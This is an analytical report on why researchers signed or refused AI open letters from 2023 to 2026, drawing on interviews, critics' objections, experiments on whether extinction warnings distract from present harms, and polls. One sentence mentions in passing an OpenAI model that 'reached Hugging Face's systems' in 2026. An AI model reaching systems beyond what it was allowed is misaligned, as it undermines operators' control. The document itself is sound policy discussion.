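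The longer form had 20 questions, including why people had signed and what they wanted the letter to achieve. On some items, people gave a rating from 1 to 5, such as for whether the letter reflected their own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. These ratings could have shown how common each view was, but Struckman and Kupiec present them only as charts in an appendix and don't discuss them. In their findings, they quote people and use words like "many" and "several" to indicate how common a view was.

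The paper was coursework and was not peer-reviewed. The students admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and about three quarters of the people they emailed did not take part. Even if all 37 contributors had rejected the apocalyptic scenario, they would make up only 26% of those contacted. So the study can't show what most early signatories believed, let alone the tens of thousands who signed later.

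Timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after a month of public criticism of the letter. A professor whose colleagues had mocked him for signing a warning they saw as science fiction had a reason to stress his other motives. The interviewees also approved how the paper represents them, which guarded against misquotation but let them soften what they had said. Several very blunt remarks about the letter remained after this review, so the people who made them probably meant them.

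### Signing a letter they disagreed with

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, one of the few AI ethics researchers among the early signatories, thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected a six-month pause. He also said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, although the letter asked OpenAI to do that.

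Other signatories did support the demand. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, who trains software engineers, went further than the letter and considered any system more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop. He argued that people should not pursue AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

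The signers shared a wish to slow AI development and a belief that a famous letter would help. Some wanted to influence the AI companies. Reiner thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors. Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist, wanted to influence governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

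Baeza-Yates signed because he expected the letter to have a public impact, "given the main signatories". His name then gave the next scholar a little more reason to sign. A list can grow this way even if many signatories think poorly of the text.

He and Winfield also confirmed to the students that they had signed, so their entries on the early list are genuine.

### What worried them

Struckman and Kupiec sorted the concerns under ten headings. Two are about causes: that developers do not understand their own models, and that they release them without the care expected of other engineers. Winfield illustrated the second by asking readers to imagine "move fast and break things" as a motto for railways. The other eight are about effects. The table compares most of these with the text of the pause letter.

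| Concern | An example from the interviews | In the pause letter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Propagandists using AI to sway politics (Andrew Barto) | Yes, in the first question |
| Unhealthy attachment to chatbots | Apps that present ChatGPT as a personal coach (Camilo Rojas) | No |
| Misuse by criminals and states | Better phishing emails (Vardi); an arms race (Phillip Isola) | No |
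| Lost jobs | Creative and white-collar work (Vardi) | Yes, in the second question |
| "AI colonialism" | Badly treated content moderators (Winfield) | No |
| Concentrated power | Companies stronger than most small states (Reiner) | Only as "unelected tech leaders" |
| Environmental damage | Building ever larger models in a climate emergency (Winfield) | No |

Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, thought it unrealistic to expect society to retrain everyone who lost work, and feared violence if a large group of people no longer had a stake in society's success. Perilli had worked for years on a leading automation product without feeling that it seriously threatened employment, but he now felt that AI did. The Future of Life Institute's April brief had made no recommendations about jobs.

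"AI colonialism" is the idea that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns by relying on cheap labour in poorer countries and spreading the values of a small group of developers. Perilli did not want the whole world to use an assistant in Microsoft Office shaped by one privileged young man at a top university. Winfield was angry that the people who filter violent and abusive posts for social media companies earn a tiny fraction of what Meta's own employees earn and get no psychological support. Days before the letter came out, moderators in Kenya had sued Meta, claiming unlawful dismissal after they tried to form a union.

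The "Stochastic Parrots" authors had attacked the pause letter partly because it ignored workers like these. Winfield shared their concern and signed anyway. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and methods behind a new model, which is close to the disclosure that the same authors demanded. The decision to sign therefore depended on whether a researcher thought a letter with this wording would do more good than harm, as well as on their views about present harms.

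But signers who worried about today's AI did not necessarily share the priorities of AI ethics research. None of the ten headings is about discrimination or surveillance. The paper's clearest regret about surveillance comes from Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president who spoke to the students but had not signed the letter. His team had released a facial recognition system without foreseeing that government agencies would use it against citizens. Few signers mentioned the environmental harms that were central to "Stochastic Parrots", though one, Arvind Tiwary, cited an estimate that ChatGPT uses half a litre of water for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions.

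Some interviewees also had fears associated with both AI ethics and AI safety. In one answer, Rosman worried both about fraudsters who clone a relative's voice and pretend to have kidnapped them, and about people using AI to make toxic agents that could kill on a large scale. Vardi, Isola and an anonymous contributor all raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, with varying degrees of certainty. Vardi considered such strict rules even though he had also told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us."

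### What the public heard

Few people outside the study could have known what the interviewed signatories thought. Struckman and Kupiec point out that only a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, became known for their opinions, while the public grouped the rest under the generic label "letter supporter". On 25 April, Tegmark published an essay in TIME warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could drive humanity extinct as a "banal side effect". Vardi made his doomsday remark three days later, in a private interview for a student paper.

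By December, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt had counted the letter as the first of two open letters on "existential risk" in *2023*, her Techdirt review of the year's "AI panic". In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) complain that this kind of risk gets most of the attention while other risks are downplayed. Their main fear is that alarming language will lead to strict rules and block useful inventions, so they are not allies of the present-harm camp. Their evidence is also a selection of headlines and essays rather than a systematic count. But it was natural to read the letter as a warning about existential risk, and that is uncomfortable for signers like Vardi, who lent their authority to a warning they did not believe.

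The signers defended the letter by saying that it got people's attention. Perilli thought nothing else could have won so much media coverage and interest from regulators. Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* reports a similar argument from another signatory, who conceded that the pause was unrealistic but said the aim had been to start a discussion. The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that UNESCO had called on governments that same week to adopt a global ethical framework for AI, but it did not show that the letter had anything to do with this.

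This defence works for someone like Joe Kwon, a researcher who makes models more reliable in unfamiliar situations. He said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to AI's risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. It works less well for Winfield, because a month of news about runaway AI does little to help Kenyan moderators get counselling.

Organisers can collect signatures from both the AI ethics and AI safety camps without changing what the public takes an appeal to mean. Readers see the text, the headlines and a few famous names, and assume that everyone on the list agrees. The organisers of later statements wanted their lists to create common knowledge of what experts think, but when people sign for many unstated reasons, a list can mislead readers about what the signers think. One remedy is to publish the signers' own reasons next to their names.

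### Explanations from signers of the 2025 appeals

The organisers of both 2025 appeals published short comments on why people signed, but only from signers they selected. There is no known interview study like Struckman and Kupiec's for either appeal, so these comments are most of the evidence on signers' reasons.

The front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has statements from eight signatories. Only Maria Ressa mentions human rights, in a warning about "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation". Most of the others write in general terms about danger to humanity or losing control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had also signed the pause letter, fears that AI can "escape our control", and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, thinks humanity is unprepared for an intelligence higher than its own. None of the statements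 are from Kate Crawford, Rachel Adams, Beeban Kidron or Marc Rotenberg, the signatories listed on that page with the clearest record of work on present harms.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines said in its press release that support had spread beyond AI scientists to "leaders in economics, human rights, and diplomacy". The organisers clearly valued the human rights signatures, but they explained very little there about why those people signed.

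AI Safety Türkiye wrote in *Global Call for Red Lines* that it had signed because binding rules are essential where AI could do the greatest harm, and that treaties on nuclear and biological weapons prove that countries can cooperate. The nearest equivalent from civil society is CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps nonprofits use AI. Wang praised the call and described his group's work as "amplifying excluded voices" in policy debates, an aim similar to that of the letter to Rishi Sunak. He wanted any treaty to include an independent body to enforce it. But he did not say whether he or AI4NGO had signed, and he mostly summarised the campaign's own case.

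Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence also gave different reasons. In comments that The Daily Beast reprinted, Stuart Russell based his argument on the developers' own view that their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Prince Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", which could refer to anything from unemployment to human extinction.

By 2026 the Future of Life Institute presented such mixed support as an achievement. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". He was talking about a declaration of AI policy priorities that labour unions and a conservative think tank had also endorsed. The newspaper noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's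 most extreme fears, but the declaration did not depend on those fears. A union could support its call for accountability for AI companies, for example, without any opinion on superintelligence, whereas Vardi had to sign a text he mostly disagreed with.

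## The reasons AI ethics scholars gave for not signing

Unlike Vardi, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors refused to support a letter they partly agreed with. AI ethics scholars gave several reasons for not signing. Organisers could have addressed some by improving the text, but others concerned the people who wrote, funded or signed the appeals.

### A disputed premise about intelligence

Reuters reported that Emily Bender, a linguist, called some of the pause letter's claims "unhinged". That week, she published a blog post asking policymakers not to fall for AI hype. She wrote that the risks in "Stochastic Parrots" were about people using AI to concentrate power and reproduce oppression, and about damage to the environment and to the information people rely on. They had never been about AI becoming too powerful, she wrote.

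Her argument is strongest if the false belief itself does harm. If a hospital manager thinks a chatbot reasons like a doctor, patients may get bad advice that nobody checks. A scholar who has spent years warning against that belief would help spread it by signing a letter about "human-competitive intelligence", even if she likes the letter's policies.

The best reply is that software can be dangerous whether or not it understands anything. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, had argued that present-day AI could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. People could see that the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 was a problem without settling whether it understood language. Dan Hendrycks instead told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. This argument may persuade someone who thinks superintelligence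 is improbable, but not someone who thinks its forecasters misunderstand what language models are.

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that the two camps disagree about what intelligence is and how to measure it. Many safety researchers are functionalists, who define a capability by what a system does, so they would say that a model that passes a law exam has some legal ability. Many ethics researchers are constructivists, who think knowledge depends on its social setting, so they ask who wrote the exam and what it leaves out about practising law. This difference would explain why higher scores do little to settle the argument, but Johnson presents it as one way of looking at the dispute and does not measure how many researchers hold either view.

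The Future of Life Institute could have answered much of Bender's objection by deleting the claim about intelligence and arguing from misuse, as it later did when answering critics. The Center for AI Safety had less scope to revise its statement, because someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy cannot sign any sentence that calls preventing it a global priority.

### Harm that is already happening

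Margaret Mitchell objected partly to who gets to set priorities. She told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," and that the pause letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters.

Her argument did not depend on future risks being unreal. Legislators have time for a limited number of hearings, and a person whom the police wrongly arrest this year needs help before they finish discussing digital minds. If the people who decide what is urgent are rarely harmed by today's systems, they may keep putting those harms second without noticing.

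Max Tegmark replied that people should take both kinds of risk seriously. Supporting action on one does not mean opposing action on the other, but the institute was asking governments for a particular response to AI while many of them were deciding what to regulate. Neither Mitchell nor Tegmark offered data on whether the institute's warnings drew attention away from present harms.

Organisers can meet this objection in the text, but adding a few words to the preamble is unlikely to be enough, since the pause letter already mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. A scholar with Mitchell's concern would want the demand itself to cover systems that harm people now, as the October 2023 letter's licences for high-risk uses would have done.

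### The wrong remedy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the pause letter the day after its release. They accepted that misinformation, safety and effects on work were real problems, but thought the letter misdescribed each one. They worried more about people relying on inaccurate AI output than about large volumes of deliberate propaganda, and more about companies gaining power over workers than about every job disappearing.

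They also thought that containment, which had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons and human cloning, would not work for language models, because these were much cheaper to build and many people already knew how. A pause on training would also do nothing about products already in use. They feared that exaggerated warnings would make companies lock down their models and leave outside researchers less able to find flaws. (Narayanan helped organise the safe harbour letter the following year, which tried to protect exactly that research.)

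The institute had a partial answer to the point about cost. Very few companies could train anything beyond GPT-4 in 2023, so halting them for six months was more practical than controlling every language model. A long halt is harder to maintain because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, it falls by about 40% in six months and far more over several years. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against an open-ended prohibition than against the pause they were criticising.

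Mitchell raised a simpler objection to the remedy, telling Reuters it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute could have fixed that by putting a computing threshold in the letter.

The extinction statement proposed no remedy, but it did not satisfy these critics either. When it appeared, Narayanan co-wrote an essay with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard that questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. They argued that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it. Lazar's name is among the early signatures on the pause letter, so he apparently rejected the extinction statement even though he had been willing to support a flawed list of policies.

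A writer in Undark asked what action to "mitigate the risk of extinction" would look like, and expected vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to computer science labs willing to use the language of longtermism. Nothing in the statement ruled out this unkind prediction.

### Sponsors and co-signers

Timnit Gebru objects to the intellectual movement behind many of the warnings. She criticised effective altruism's influence on AI safety in a 2022 essay for Wired. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they connect to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise a utopia through AI and people who fear an apocalypse share much of the same worldview.

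A famous signature on a letter also adds to the organiser's standing with journalists, donors and governments. If Gebru thinks the Future of Life Institute uses that standing to do harm, she has a reason not to sign a letter even if she agrees with every word. An idea can be true whatever its history, and many people who worry about catastrophe are not longtermists, but these points are more useful for deciding what to believe about extinction than for deciding whether to sign.

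Funding added to the suspicion. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Tegmark told Reuters that Elon Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". After the extinction statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The center did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding.

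Dori-Hacohen's complaint about Musk was more personal. She found it "pretty rich" that he had signed a letter warning of propaganda, given a reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data, which she said had directly affected her lab's work on misinformation. A scholar cannot fully assess the risk posed by co-signers before she agrees to sign, because an organiser can add names afterwards.

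Changing the wording does not address these objections. An organiser can publish its funders and show people the confirmed signatories before they sign, but meeting Gebru's objection would probably require a different organiser.

### Company heads and the rules they want

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian in June 2023 that the executives warning about AI were "the people who could actually pause" it. PC Gamer made the same point jokingly in its headline "AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry".

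She argues that Sam Altman's signature is weak evidence that he believes the warning. Signing one sentence requires almost no sacrifice from him and makes him look responsible, whereas OpenAI would lose money and perhaps its lead if it halted a training run. An academic who signs alongside him gives him credibility he has done nothing to earn.

The usual defence is that a company that stops alone loses to a rival, so its leaders need governments to restrain everyone at once. That is a real problem for a unilateral pause, but a weaker excuse for the three company heads who signed the same statement in May 2023. They could have announced what they would stop doing if the others agreed. They could also have disclosed training data or protected outside testers without waiting for anyone.

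Other critics thought the executives wanted to shape regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared their calls for rules with the strategy of social media companies, which asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table" when governments wrote it. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that the statement lobbied policymakers to work on risk mitigation while OpenAI was funding its own ideas for democratic ways of steering AI. A company that wanted to avoid regulation of its current product would benefit if the rules covered hypothetical future systems instead.

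Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, and two legal scholars argued in 2017 that making AI systems legal persons would let the people behind them escape liability. The DAIR statement made a similar complaint about the wording of the pause letter.

A rule may benefit companies and still be worth having. Requiring approval for new medicines favours large drug firms, which can afford the trials, but it also protects patients. Industry's self-interest also doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Organisers can address this objection by demanding rules that companies dislike, such as strict liability, and by keeping company heads off the list of signatories.

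### Similar objections from other people

Some people who fear catastrophe from AI also refused to sign because they disagreed with the proposed remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed the pause letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. Dean Ball objected to the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

People worried about existential risk also complain that texts ignore the most important harm. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, criticises *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's 2026 encyclical, for not discussing existential risk at all. He thinks the omission implies that such a risk is too remote to deserve serious attention. Mitchell had made nearly the same argument about active harms, and both critics took an omission as a sign of how the authors ranked harms.

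Many technologists with no particular connection to AI ethics rejected the premise. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon, dismissed the extinction statement as "a 'look at me' by software people" and thought global warming and nuclear weapons were the real dangers. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reported that BCS, the British computing body, had called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. BCS, which certifies computing professionals and so had an interest in the remedy it proposed, wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI instead.

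Gebru's account of the ideology and Mitchell's question about whose suffering counts as urgent are more distinctive because they come from the subject matter of AI ethics, which includes who benefits from a particular description of a technology.

### The Vatican appeal of September 2025

In September 2025, Abeba Birhane, a well-known AI ethics scholar, helped write an appeal with several people who had organised or advised on the earlier ones. Birhane is a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and studies how AI discriminates against vulnerable people and minorities. The group, convened by a Vatican foundation, also included Tegmark, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

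*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists 18 drafters, including Birhane, the Nigerian digital rights campaigner Nnenna Nwakanma, and Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of The Ethical Tech Society. Riccardo Luna, the coordinator, had invited people from different disciplines and parts of the world. The group met online for several months, as another member recalls in Unternehmertag's *Was ich im Vatikan über künstliche Intelligenz gelernt habe*, and then gathered in Rome to finish the text.

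One of the drafters recounts in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) that the group went through the document line by line in discussions that were "at times heated", cutting adjectives, arguing over commas and debating the meaning of "superintelligence". Hinton and Yuval Noah Harari followed online because they could not travel to Rome. The drafter does not say who wanted which clause.

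The result, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, is about a thousand words long and contains eleven principles. The table compares it with the objections raised in 2023.

| Objection in 2023 | What the Vatican appeal contains |
| --- | --- |
| Treats software as an agent | Only humans have moral and legal agency; no legal personhood for AI |
| Ignores active harms | Begins with inequality, concentrated power and environmental damage; asks scientists and companies to listen to data workers |
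| Leaves existing products alone | Independent testing before deployment and throughout a system's life; no life-or-death decisions by AI |
| Objectionable sponsor | A Vatican foundation convened the group, though Tegmark was one of the drafters |
| Company heads could simply act | No head of a leading AI lab among the drafters |
| Serves industry's aims | Opposes AI monopolies; wants a binding treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers |
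| False premise about intelligence | Still refers to technologies "with the potential to surpass human intelligence" |

The appeal also rules out developing superintelligence without "clear and broad public consent" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The condition about scientific consensus appears in the same words in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released the following month. Tegmark worked on both, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

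Birhane backed the appeal. In Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025), she included herself among those who produced the declaration and called it an "important move" towards a future of dignity, justice and rights. She added that this future required confronting the use of AI "to power genocide and enable mass surveillance". The appeal is milder, as it does not mention genocide and opposes "illegal wars of aggression" and "unwarranted" mass surveillance, so governments could argue that their own war is legal or their own surveillance is justified.

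There is reason to take Birhane's praise at face value, even though a university press office naturally presents its researcher's trip as a success. She was evidently willing to embarrass a host. In *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview with Goudarzi (2025), she discussed how the organisers of a UN summit in Geneva two months earlier had asked her, hours before her keynote, to remove references to Palestine and Israel from her slides and to replace "genocide" with "war crimes".

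Her support shows that a scholar from the present-harm camp could accept a conditional ban on superintelligence as part of a larger text, but not that she would sign the institute's statement, where that ban is the only demand. She does not appear to have published a longer account of the drafting or explained what she thought of the clause. She may have considered it important, or a reasonable concession in return for the passages on data workers and corporate power.

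It is also unclear what made the difference. The Vatican appeal had a different convenor, a much longer text, and AI ethics researchers among its authors, which was a large change from the pause letter. But the Vatican was not neutral about the premise. Benanti, who was the group's scientific coordinator, argues in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that there is a moral imperative to ensure AI never becomes humanity's master.

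Alondra Nelson and Bengio had brought the camps together in this way before the Vatican did, by co-sponsoring a declaration on AI as a global public good. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* describes the declaration, whose signatories included officials from Alibaba, IBM and the Center for AI Safety. It called on researchers to cooperate inclusively, conduct research transparently and assess risks, so nobody had to accept a forecast about superintelligence to sign.

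### Did the reasons change in 2025?

AI ethics scholars seem to have published no refusals of the Global Call or the Statement on Superintelligence as detailed as those of 2023. That does not mean they had come to support such appeals. "Stochastic Parrots" had a special reason to answer the pause letter, which cited the paper, because silence could have looked like consent. The short texts of 2025 put nobody in that position.

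Books and essays from that year suggest that the main critics held similar views. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treated predictions of doom and promises of salvation as two versions of the same hype. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in "AI as Normal Technology", and expected its effects to spread over decades. They argued for resilience, meaning a society better able to cope with failures and misuse, and against restricting who can build powerful models. Both works came out before the two appeals, but their arguments apply even more directly to a prohibition on superintelligence than to a six-month pause.

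Whittaker also stayed with her earlier subjects. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* summarises a later panel at which she explained how AI agents built into operating systems threaten privacy and security. This risk comes from increasingly autonomous AI, but in products companies already sell.

The organisers had changed more than their critics had. Whittaker's objection did not apply to the Statement on Superintelligence, because no head of a leading American AI company signed it. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes AI monopolies and calls on companies to describe their systems' capabilities and limits honestly. Bender could agree with the call for honesty, although she and the institute would probably disagree about which descriptions are honest.

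### Refusal and silence

At least five of the twenty AI ethics scholars on the panel openly rejected the pause letter, counting Narayanan's post. The other fifteen are not among the early signatories, but they did not necessarily reject the letter. Some may have objected on social media or in private, and others may have agreed with it but never got around to signing.

Many scholars were probably never asked. The Future of Life Institute approached people before both of its launches, and organisers usually start with those they know. A researcher who first reads about a letter in the news, after a thousand people have signed it, may see little point in adding her name. Some academics also avoid open letters on principle, because they don't want to endorse wording they didn't help write.

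Some scholars may also have stayed silent because of their employers, as Hinton did while he worked for Google. But not everyone in industry is barred from signing. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, two of the fifteen, work at Microsoft, whose chief scientific officer signed the extinction statement. Kate Crawford, who also has a post there, signed the Global Call.

Organisers could make the low number of signatures much easier to interpret by publishing how many AI ethics scholars they invited and how many declined. If 190 out of 200 declined, the text or the organisers' reputation was probably the problem, but if only five were invited, the low number has more to do with how few were asked.

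## Experiments and polls: whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

In 2023, Margaret Mitchell and Max Tegmark lacked data on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. Researchers have since collected some of that data, but nearly all of it is about public opinion.

The claim that extinction warnings crowd out present harms can mean at least four things. People who hear about extinction may worry less about discrimination or lost jobs. Newspapers may print fewer stories about present harms, foundations may give less money to the people who study them, or legislators and regulators may spend less time on them. One of these can be true without the others. For example, voters might still worry about biased hiring software while a Senate committee spends its only AI hearing of the month on bioweapons.

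### The Zurich experiments

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

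One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few would look significant by chance.

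| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
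| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people take existential harm somewhat more seriously. In February they also raised concern about immediate harm, whereas the distraction claim is that such warnings reduce it.

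The drop of 0.42 points in May is the only result that fits the claim. Its P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. Half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so a difference between the countries might also explain the different results. Based on the unadjusted P value in June, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A large loss of concern is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one remains possible.

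Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few frightening articles don't make people stop caring about discrimination and misinformation.

### What the ratings do not measure

Asking people how serious job losses would be reminds them of job losses, but the distraction claim is partly about what people think of when nobody reminds them. An open question such as "What worries you about AI?" would test it better. The participants could also rate every harm a ten, so they didn't have to choose between harms the way legislators do.

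The control group read nothing, so the comparison also leaves out the effect of one story replacing another. When an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about wrongful arrests, readers don't see the second one.

The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines read in one sitting, whereas the extinction statement was part of months of coverage. Participants read news items, not an open letter signed by famous people. The design cannot show how a senator or a foundation's grants officer would react.

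The researchers' comments are more cautious than their title. Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue to the contrary that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

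There is no known independent replication. The nearest later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. The researchers argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't connect extinction to their own lives, and that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction warnings may be too weak to push out other worries, and an organiser from the catastrophic-risk camp could help their own cause by talking about present harms. But the four researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, and they were looking for messages that mobilise people, not testing whether one worry displaces another.

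### Press coverage, money and officials' time

Observational evidence on the other three versions of the claim is thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains one difficulty by splitting the distraction argument into causal steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the fears. Nearly every AI topic got more attention in 2023, so a rise or fall in attention to one topic is weak evidence of another's influence.

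Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. That counts against a crude version of the crowding-out claim, in which interest in present harms collapses, but searches might have risen even more without the warnings. Searches are also only a rough stand-in for press coverage, and a proper test would have to count articles on each subject over several years.

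The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. DAIR got $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three in 2021. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over what period. So these organisations did not lose their funding when extinction became news. However, foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and two recipients don't represent a whole field. The foundations may even have given more because the extinction debate alarmed them. The present-harm camp's share of all AI funding could also have shrunk while its grants grew.

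The best evidence for the distraction claim concerns how officials spend their time. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects close to catastrophic risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government's reason for this was that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That is reasonable if those processes were getting enough attention, but the agenda of a two-day meeting can't show whether they were.

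### Polls on the pause and the extinction statement

Polls can't directly test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, but they show how much public support an appeal could draw. Their results depend a lot on how the questions are worded.

In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans about a pause on some AI research. In June it asked 2,407 people about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Later polls asked about stronger demands. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes one of these polls, and another was conducted for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams reported on a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress about a bill from two progressive lawmakers.

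| Date | Pollster or report | Question | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Pause some AI research | 51% | 25% |
| June 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Agree with the extinction statement | 59% | 26% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | Pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
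| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |

YouGov found 58–61% support for a pause shortly before Rethink Priorities found 51%. One YouGov version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities thought this more neutral wording might explain the gap. Mentioning opponents can't explain it alone, because another YouGov version included a statement of opposition and still found 60% support.

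In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. A ban easily beat having no rules, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. The institute campaigns for rules on advanced AI and used opt-in online panels, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but both results come from the same survey.

People can also agree with a warning without being very worried. In June 2023, 59% agreed with the extinction statement, yet Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. That figure had hardly changed from 71% in April, despite two months of alarming headlines. The most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was 15%. In the June report, Elsey and Moss warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support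 particular policies.

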